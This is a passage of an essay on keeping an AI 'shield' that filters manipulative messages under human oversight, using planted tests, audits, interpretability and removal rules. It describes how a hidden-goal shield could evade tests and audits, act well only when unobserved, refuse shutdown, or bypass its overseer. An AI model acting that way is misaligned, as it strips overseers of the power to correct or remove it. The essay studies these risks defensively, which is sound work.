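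A shield with a hidden goal has something to lose, because the company may replace it. Suppose testers wrote one in 20 of the manipulative messages it receives, and it can't tell which. If it deliberately lets 50 manipulative messages through, there is a 92% chance that at least one is a test. If it waits and lets through just one message that matters to it, the chance is 5%. In Rahman's model, very large payments can make up for rare tests, but a company can't do much worse to a shield than delete it.

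The tests also have to stay secret. In another of Rahman's examples, an employer sometimes secretly tells a worker, Friday, to shirk, and pays a monitor, Robinson, for correctly reporting whether Friday worked. If Friday tells Robinson about the instruction, Robinson can collect his pay without watching Friday. A company would run the same risk if it had the research system write the planted messages, since the system could mark them so that the shield would recognise them. It would be safer to have human testers or an unrelated AI write them.

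The company then has to trust its testers. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain of guardians who monitor one another and have no ethical motives. If neighbouring guardians can make corrupt deals, and rewards and punishments are limited, nobody in the chain does any real monitoring. Adding people to watch the testers therefore isn't enough unless someone is honest for reasons other than pay.

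### Audits of blocked messages

Auditors can check how the shield handled real messages, whereas planted tests cover only the kinds of manipulation that testers have thought of. The auditors take a random sample of the messages the shield blocked, read the originals and decide whether it should have blocked them. This is the most direct check on a shield that steers the manager by choosing what she sees. If the shield only adds warnings, they can instead sample the messages it left unmarked.

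The regress objection assumes that the shield controls every channel. An audit removes that control only if the company's mail system copies each message before the shield handles it, and the shield doesn't choose which copies are checked. If the shield keeps the only log, it can leave out evidence against itself.

A fairly small sample is enough to detect frequent mistakes. If 2% of blocks are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake:

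1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

But if the only wrong block is one decisive message among 10,000, the same sample has only a 1.5% chance of including it.

| Wrong blocks | Chance that a sample of 150 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost certain | 29 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| One message in 10,000 | 1.5% | 9,500 |

An audit is therefore better at catching a shield that often makes mistakes than one that wrongly blocks a message only when it matters most. Auditors can improve their chances by checking where a single block would matter most. Before the manager decides whether to release a system, for instance, auditors could read every blocked message from people who worked on it. If there are 300 of these, reading them all is feasible and would turn up the decisive one. Auditors should select messages by sender and date, which the mail system records,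 rather than by the shield's own labels.

Auditors also need time to read carefully. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe cybersecurity analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. An auditor who must review 1,000 messages by Friday may start accepting the shield's verdicts without much thought.

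The harder problem is that auditors have to read the manipulative messages that the shield kept from the manager. If an attacker can persuade anyone of anything, it can persuade the auditors too. The company can limit the damage by choosing auditors who have no power over the AI being overseen. They can't approve its release, give it access to files or advise the manager about it, so an attacker that persuades an auditor still doesn't get the decision it wanted.

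A deceived auditor can still do harm, though. Suppose 3 of the 150 sampled blocks are wrong. If 5% of the manipulative messages fool the auditors, they will count about 7 of the 147 correct blocks as mistakes and report about 10 mistakes instead of 3. The company might then replace a good shield or make it more lenient.

The company could estimate how often this happens by adding manipulative messages of its own to the sample. It could also let auditors report only a count, with no quotations or arguments, and have a second group review any message before the manager sees it. These rules would probably work well against today's chatbots. But a far more persuasive attacker might convince an auditor to break them and speak to the manager in person, so auditors may need to work somewhere separate from her.

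### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mathematicians and programmers who work with Lean certified it as correct the next day.

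According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human yet understood the proof. People could still be confident in it without relying on anything Claude told them, because persuasion can't make a proof checker accept a mistake.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that having one computer check another's work sounds circular. But the part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, called the kernel, is small and follows fixed logical rules, unlike an AI model. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and an error in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

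Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers the Lean community used come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The community also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

According to the regress objection, each new checker is as hard to verify as the last. Here a simple program, small enough for experts to examine, checked the work of a very capable AI. This is a counterexample to the claim that only an equally capable AI could do the checking.

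People still had to check that the proof was of the right statement. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* describes four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any proof in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? A computer can help a lot with the last three, but people have to answer the first. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy, because the statement fits on one line and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

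Nobody has a comparable statement of "this message is not manipulative". To define manipulation formally, someone would have to specify three things:

- **What is true.** The message may concern a test result or a colleague's motives, and no logical rule can establish those.
- **How this reader would respond.** A sentence that exploits one person's fears may leave another unmoved, so the definition would need an accurate model of the reader's mind.
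- **What counts as a good reason.** Philosophers don't agree on this, and Dai thinks that settling it could take decades.

A company could pick a simpler definition, such as "contains no false statement", and have a computer check messages about mathematics against it. But a shield can mislead with carefully chosen truths, so a message could meet this definition and still be manipulative. The result would be a correct proof of the wrong statement, which is the mistake Buzzard's first question is meant to prevent.

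Some narrower claims about a shield are easy to state exactly, and a short program can check them without interpreting the messages. If a shield may only add comments, the program can compare each message before and after to confirm that the original is intact. If a shield may block messages but has to announce each block, the program can count messages and notices. When 400 messages arrive, the number delivered plus the number of block notices should equal 400.

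These checks confirm that the shield has no more power than its owners gave it, which rules out silent blocking and secret rewriting. They can't show that its comments are fair or that it blocked the right messages.

### Comparison with an independent build

Programmers have faced a problem much like the regress objection. They write software as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the executable code that a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that could secretly insert harmful code into other programs. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it also inserted the code for doing this. The compiler's source code looked harmless, so nobody could find the problem by reading it.

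Rebuilding the compiler from its clean source code doesn't help, because the old compiler has to do the rebuilding. Using another compiler seems to raise the same problem, since somebody had to compile that one too. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't entirely create themselves.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect the attack, from an idea by Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, in which the suspect compiler compiled itself, it works as follows:

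1. Use a second, unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler. Its executable code will look different from the suspect's, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler does only what its source code specifies, it and the new compiler translate programs the same way, so they should turn the same source code into identical executable code. If the suspect contains a hidden trick that is missing from the source code, the two results will differ.

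The second compiler can be slow, and it can even be malicious as long as its own tricks don't affect the comparison. To escape detection, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. That is much harder than corrupting one, particularly because defenders can choose the second compiler after the attack or write one themselves, as Wheeler points out. He tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

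A reader objected in the comments on *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* (2013) that Wheeler's method doesn't fully solve Thompson's problem, because it still needs a trusted compiler to start from, and people have to trust whoever supplied it. Wheeler thinks nobody can avoid trusting others, and that the real problem was that people had no practical way to independently verify what others supply.

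The method still requires some trust, but it replaces complete trust in one program with the much weaker assumption that an attacker hasn't corrupted two programs in matching ways. The regress objection treats a checker as useless until someone has verified it, but an unverified checker provides evidence here because matching corruption is unlikely and a machine can compare the results.

It provides stronger evidence when the compilers differ more. Developers used the method to check GNU Mes, a compiler meant as a safe starting point for building other software. They rebuilt it on three operating systems and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it increased confidence only to a limited extent, because all three systems used versions of GCC and shared many other components. Agreement between shields built on related models is limited evidence for the same reason.

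A company can apply part of this method to its shield. Once its experts have carefully examined and approved one version, they can calculate a digital fingerprint of its files and check every day that the manager's shield has the same one. An outside firm can rebuild the ordinary software around the AI model and compare the results. A similar rebuild of Alpöge's proof, done independently on a computer with no network connection, reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the proof file.

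The AI model itself is harder to check. If a compiler passes the bit-by-bit comparison, people can learn what it does by reading its source code, but a neural network has no such readable description, only billions of numbers produced by training. Repeating the training exactly could show that nobody altered the numbers afterwards, but not what they make the shield do. Training a second shield independently would produce different numbers even if both shields were good, so the comparison would fail.

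### Looking inside the shield

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. If they could do this reliably, a company could look for a hidden goal in a shield without relying on what the shield says about itself. Two shields with identical records of messages and verdicts might still differ internally, so inspecting them can provide evidence that the records don't contain.

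Such evidence may become more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that it may become harder to catch problems by reading what models write, because models are doing more of their thinking without putting it into words. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A shield's written reasons for blocking a message may likewise reveal less and less about its actual reasons.

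The team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. It has made progress on tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, where the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals.

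Some researchers are more optimistic about complete explanations. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of the neural responses examined have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Even if researchers knew what every neuron in a shield does, they would still have to work out whether the neurons together serve a hidden goal.

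An unreliable detector can still be useful. Suppose one shield in ten has a hidden goal, and a detector flags 95% of those shields and 5% of the others. If it flags a shield, the chance that the shield has a hidden goal rises from 10% to about 68%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

It is hard to know whether the 95% and 5% figures are right. Researchers can measure them on shields they have deliberately given a hidden goal, but a goal that arose by accident in training might look different inside the network, and nobody has a collection of shields with accidental goals to test.

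Tools that use a language model to translate the shield's internal activity into sentences have another weakness, because the manager is again reading something an AI wrote, and the translation could be misleading. A detector that produces a single number gives less detail but leaves little room for persuasion. The company should also have the results read by someone the shield never addresses.

### Testing before anyone relies on the shield

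A company can also test the shield before the manager reads anything it has written, so that it has had no chance to influence her. Testers run it on a computer that can't send messages out, give it messages already known to be manipulative or not, and record only its verdicts. If the shield catches all of 300 randomly chosen manipulative messages, the testers can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1% of messages of that kind, because a shield that missed 1% would have only a 5% chance of catching all 300.

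The testers still have to assume that the shield will behave in use as it did in testing. A hostile shield might detect that nobody is reading its warnings and that no real decision depends on them, then behave well until both change. Planted messages help because they reach the shield during its normal work, when it has fewer clues that someone is testing it.

The manager also has to trust whoever does the testing. If her own company built the shield, it may want the shield to pass. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, but they depend on the company for access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards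 would detect this.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If something is missing, Apollo may explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. A manager who read such a report about her shield could give it more weight than the shield's own assurances, and would know roughly where the report's gaps were.

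The test result applies only to the version that the testers examined. Suppose the company updates its shield every month, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault. After three years, there is about a 52% chance that at least one has done so:

1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.52

The company can test each update before installing it, preferably with testers who have never used the shield, because people who have worked with an earlier version for a year may already trust the shield too much.

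A shield can also change without an update. If it remembers past conversations, it could learn from a year of exchanges with the manager which warnings she ignores and which phrases reassure her. Apart from the memory, its files would still match the approved fingerprint, but it would be better at influencing her than the shield the testers examined. The company could clear the memory regularly, but the shield would then lose knowledge that helps it protect her. Otherwise, testers would have to keep examining copies that include the memory for as long as she uses the shield.

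## Can overseers keep the power to overrule or remove the shield?

Tests and audits are of little use unless overseers can act on the results by overruling the shield or switching it off. But an attacker's best move may be to talk them into doing so. Suppose the manager decides that her shield blocks too many honest messages and orders it to shut down. She may have found a real fault, or an attacker may have persuaded her. If the shield treats her order as the result of manipulation and refuses it, she has lost control of the shield, even if its goal really is to help her.

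### The removal trap

A shield could fall into this trap without a hidden goal or a reasoning error. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers have manipulated 50 out of 1,000 overseers, and half of those 50 order their shields to shut down. Of the other 950, 2% give the same order because they have found a fault. Manipulation then accounts for 25 of the 44 orders, or 57%, and the other 19 are given for good reasons.

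A shield that had only these figures would correctly infer that any such order probably resulted from manipulation. If it refused for that reason, it would refuse all 44 orders, and nobody could remove a faulty shield. A real shield would have more information, such as what the manager had been reading, but a faulty one might misjudge that too.

A reader of Max Harms's work on corrigibility illustrated the general problem with an extreme example, a series of images that changes the preferences of anyone who sees it. An AI should treat someone who has seen the images as a victim, not as an overseer who has legitimately changed her mind. The reader pointed out that an AI with the wrong idea of its overseer might behave exactly like one with the right idea until it was smart enough to manipulate her this way, so earlier tests could miss the difference.

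An AI that mistakes its overseer's legitimate change of mind for manipulation stops accepting her authority, so she can't correct it. If it instead treats some kind of manipulation as legitimate, it can use that method on her itself, and it may have reason to, since it could give her preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the AI is a shield, this second mistake also lets an outside attacker use the method to get her to remove the shield.

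Harms agreed that this was the murkiest part of the proposal. Harms defines a corrigible AI as one that helps its overseer "freely" fix its flaws, meaning that nothing outside her is controlling her values or hiding options from her. "Freely" is meant to rule out an AI that obeys its overseer while secretly controlling what she wants. But a shield could also use the word as an excuse to disobey, since an overseer under an attacker's influence isn't acting freely either.

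Cora, the imaginary corrigible AI in Harms's stories, mostly rejects that excuse. When her overseer, Prince, orders her into a coma from which she may never wake, she obeys at once. She obeys even if she thinks she would be more useful awake, because her reluctance might come from a fault in her own reasoning. Harms is less sure what Cora should do if an intruder who wants to alter her to serve him forces Prince at gunpoint to give the order. She might shut down, or pretend to and look for a chance to help.

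Harms also tried to express non-manipulation mathematically, by penalising an AI if its overseer's values drift from what they would have been without the AI. This baseline suits a household servant better than a shield, because an attacker might have changed the overseer's values if the shield had been absent. The penalty could then apply to a shield that kept those values intact. Harms later discarded the whole mathematical framework after finding that it could reward an AI for ruining the world.

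### How early mistakes could become permanent

In his debate with Paul Christiano, Wei Dai raised a worry about message filters that suggests the trap applies to improving a shield as well as removing it. If a filter relies on a poor model of how honest people behave, somebody has to propose a better model. But the filter's users can't tell whether that person is trying to improve the model or attack them. Dai feared that people might then be unable to cooperate to fix their filters, and the original mistakes would become permanent.

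For example, suppose the manager's shield wrongly treats a sudden change of opinion as a sign that someone has been compromised. An engineer who used to defend the shield discovers this fault and emails her a correction. Because his email shows a sudden change of opinion, the shield blocks it, and the manager doesn't see the evidence that her shield is faulty.

Dai imagined a society in which nearly everyone relies on such filters. A single company is better placed, because its engineers can change the shield's software without the shield's agreement. They can also discuss changes in person or through a mail system that the shield doesn't handle. This protection weakens if the company shields all its internal communication, because the engineers would then judge each other's proposals through the filters they wanted to fix.

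### What a guarantee would require of the human

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions under which the power to shut down an AI is enough to protect people. Their running example is a chatbot that wants to keep its user talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it could respond to such a request by opening a new chat window. They call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

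- **Obedience.** The AI shuts down whenever the human asks it to.
- **Vigilance.** The AI ensures that the human asks whenever letting it continue would be worse, on average, than shutting it down, given the information the human has.
- **Caution.** Shutting the AI down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the human does at least as well on average as the neutral level. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the human asks the AI to shut down and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, and shutting down is acceptable because of the caution condition.

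Vigilance demands a lot of the human because the comparison depends on what the AI will actually do, not on what the human believes it will do. If the manager thinks her shield blocks nothing when it actually blocks every damning report, she may reason well from her beliefs and still leave it on, even though she has the power to switch it off. The guarantee also requires vigilance with certainty, so it can fail if the human lapses even occasionally.

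The conditions allow unnecessary shutdowns, since a human who always asks for one counts as vigilant. This seems to resolve the removal trap in favour of obedience, because a manager whom an attacker persuades to remove a good shield has only been overcautious. But overcaution is harmless only if the caution condition holds. Although switching off a chatbot usually leaves its user safe, the condition often won't hold for a shield, because switching it off may leave the manager unprotected from an attacker.

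Carey and Everitt include the caution condition because an AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A shield might become indispensable without being designed to, if the manager's own skill at recognising manipulation fades so much that she is right to keep the shield even though she no longer trusts it. Her company could reduce this problem by stopping all release decisions when the shield is off, so that removing it doesn't expose her to an attacker while she can still approve releases.

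The definition of shutdown instructability doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and still meet the definition if people were better off overall. Vigilance and caution also depend on what is truly good for the human. If engineers could specify that for an AI, the AI would hardly need instructions, so the definition is more useful as a goal than as a method for building such an AI.

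The paper also explains why a shield shouldn't disobey the manager for her own good. One version of the chatbot manipulates its user, then does the opposite of whatever the user asks. It still works out what the user really wants and shuts down whenever it should, so its results are good. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would still do the opposite of what they asked. Likewise, a shield that overrules a manipulated manager may get good results while it understands her interests, but she can't correct it when it misunderstands them.

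### Why a well-meaning AI might not ask

Even an AI that wants exactly what its overseer wants can have a reason to bypass her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, shows this with a game in which the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. The AI may act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve the action or switch it off. Earlier versions of the game assumed that the human knew everything the AI knew, so a helpful AI had no reason to avoid the off switch.

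In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the AI doesn't know which. The AI has written code that works properly on only one of the two systems, and she doesn't know which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows how good or bad running the code is for both the person and the AI. If the code doesn't run, both get zero.

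| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **She has the old system** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **She has the new system** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, she does best to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one. The average result is 1:

(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1

The AI can do better by running code for the old system without asking, since the worst that can happen is a loss of 1, and waiting only when the code is for the new system. The average is then 1.75:

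(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75

So under the best plan for both of them, she has no chance to stop the AI half the time. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human knows nothing useful that the AI doesn't, the AI never needs to wait for her.

A shield that blocks messages is in a similar position, because it has read things the manager hasn't. In the game, the problem disappears if the AI can tell the human everything it has seen. If it could say which system its code was for, she could approve only the two good combinations, so the average would rise to 2 and the AI would always wait for her decision. But the shield can't tell the manager everything about a manipulative message without showing her the message, which it is meant to prevent.

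A shield may not become more deferential by telling the overseer part of what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the AI a wider but still limited choice of messages can make it wait less often under the best plan. Giving the human more information of her own can have the same effect. In a version with three operating systems, the AI always waits if she knows only roughly which one she has. If she knows exactly, it waits for one kind of code and runs the other without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to about 1.33.

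These results assume a single decision, a rational human and an AI with the same goal, and they ignore any time or effort that asking takes. They describe the best possible plan, which a real language model may not follow. A company can also deliberately choose a worse plan. In the file example, always asking lowers the average payoff by 0.75, and that loss may be worth accepting to keep control over an AI whose goals might not match its overseer's.

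### Keeping the decision out of the shield's hands

A company can avoid the removal trap if the shield never has to decide whether an order to remove it is genuine. The order can go to whoever runs the mail system, and that person can disconnect the shield without consulting it. The manager also needs to be able to overrule the shield's individual decisions, and how easily she can do that depends on how much power the shield has over messages.

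If the shield only gives advice, the overseer can overrule it by ignoring it. But an attacker who persuades her to ignore the shield doesn't need to get it removed. In the human trial, the attacker got the decision it wanted about three times in ten even when participants had the warden's advice.

If the shield blocks messages openly, the overseer can see from its notices when it has blocked one, and the company can let her ask for the original. But an attacker could send a harmless-looking message that says, "Your shield is hiding my safety report, so ask to see it." If she did, she would read the message the shield had blocked. The company could have a colleague who has no say over the release read it instead, but she would then depend on the colleague's judgment. If the shield blocks messages silently, her only option is to remove the whole shield, and she may never see a reason to do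 so.

The shield could instead expire unless people renew it. Reviewers would then have to make a fresh case for keeping it, so it couldn't survive just because nobody got round to removing it. However, an attacker could try to block a renewal, and more frequent renewals would give it more chances. For example, reviewers might have a 30% chance of rejecting a bad shield at each renewal, while an attacker might have a 2% chance of blocking the renewal of a good one.

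| Renewal is due | Average time before reviewers reject a bad shield | Chance that an attacker blocks at least one renewal of a good shield in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 3.3 months | 70% |
| Every three months | 10 months | 33% |
| Every year | 3.3 years | 10% |

The 30% figure could also fall if reviewers started approving renewals out of habit or if the shield became better at persuading them.

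The company can also set the rules for removal before anyone is under pressure, including whether removal needs one person or two. Suppose two people would both make the right decision if left alone, but an attacker or a bad shield has an independent 20% chance of persuading each of them to make the wrong one.

| Rule | Attacker gets a good shield removed | Bad shield stays in place |
|---|---|---|
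| Both must agree to remove it | 4% | 36% |
| Either can remove it alone | 36% | 4% |

Neither rule protects against both dangers. The second rule becomes much safer if removing the shield also suspends release decisions until both people agree to resume them. An attacker who gets the shield removed then gains a delay instead of an approval. A delay still helps a competitor who only wants to slow the company down, and it could hold up something urgent, such as a security fix.

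A shield can object to an order without resisting it. In another of Harms's stories, Cora serves both Prince and his friend Harry. While Prince sleeps, Harry orders her into a coma so that he can alter her mind himself. She shouts to wake Prince, asks Harry whether he is sure, and then obeys. A shield could similarly alert everyone with authority over it before shutting down, though a bad shield could use the alert for one last attempt at persuasion. Giving the alert a fixed wording would limit that risk.

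One reader suggested that Cora could commit in advance not to shut down if an intruder threatened Prince, and make sure intruders knew it. This might deter threats, but Cora would still have to decide which orders were given under threat. A fixed rule avoids this problem only if people can apply it without relying on the shield's judgment, for instance by checking who gave the order and whether the required number of people agreed. But such a rule also applies when the shield is right and everyone who can remove it has been fooled.

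### How courts keep evidence from juries

American courts have long withheld information from decision-makers to improve their decisions. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice "substantially" outweigh its value as proof. Indiana University's *Rule 403* also lists confusing the issues, misleading the jury and wasting time. For instance, a judge might keep a gruesome photograph from the jury if it would anger them but do little to show who committed the crime.

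The word "substantially" favours letting evidence in, and a shield could follow the same standard by delivering messages in doubtful cases. Under the official notes to the rule, reproduced in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), judges should also consider whether instructing the jury on how to use the evidence would be effective, and may consider whether the same point can be proved another way. Before blocking a message, a shield that followed these notes would consider adding a warning instead and look for a plainer source of the same facts.

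Rule 103 deals with a judge's mistakes. A lawyer who wants to challenge the exclusion of evidence on appeal generally has to make an "offer of proof", which puts on record what the evidence would have shown. The judge keeps this from the jury as far as practicable. An appeal court can then check whether the judge was right to exclude the photograph without the jury having to see it, and may order a new trial if the mistake was serious enough. Audits of blocked messages could check a shield's decisions in the same way.

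The comparison with courts fails in several ways. Overseers need to be able to remove their shield, but jurors can't dismiss the judge, so courts offer no solution to the removal trap. Each side's lawyers also usually know what evidence the judge has excluded and have a reason to appeal. An honest engineer may not know that a shield has blocked his email, and the sender who complains most loudly may be the attacker.

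Courts also assume that judges can look at prejudicial evidence and remain fair. This is plausible for a photograph, but much less so for a message from an extremely persuasive AI. Appeals can also take years, and while a court can still order a new trial after that long, a company may be unable to recall a dangerous AI system once other people have copies of it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act lets people overrule AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include some used in hiring and law enforcement. The Act doesn't name AI shields as a high-risk category, but it could cover a shield that formed part of such a system. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to enable human overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse a system's output "in any particular situation". Overseers must also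 be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 makes no exception for manipulated overseers. If it applied to a shield, it would be hard to justify letting the shield refuse the manager's orders whenever the shield suspected manipulation. The requirement for a safe state resembles Carey and Everitt's caution condition, and for a shield it would be a reason to suspend decisions when someone presses the button.

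Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output. This addresses part of the vigilance problem, since an overseer who trusts her shield too much won't use the stop button. But knowing about the bias doesn't necessarily remove it, and an overseer who knows that people over-rely on AI may still be unable to tell whether she is doing so.

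The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Any one overseer can still disregard the result, so one person can stop an action that needs two to approve it. The same arrangement would suit the manager's release decisions.

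These obligations are not yet in force. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028.
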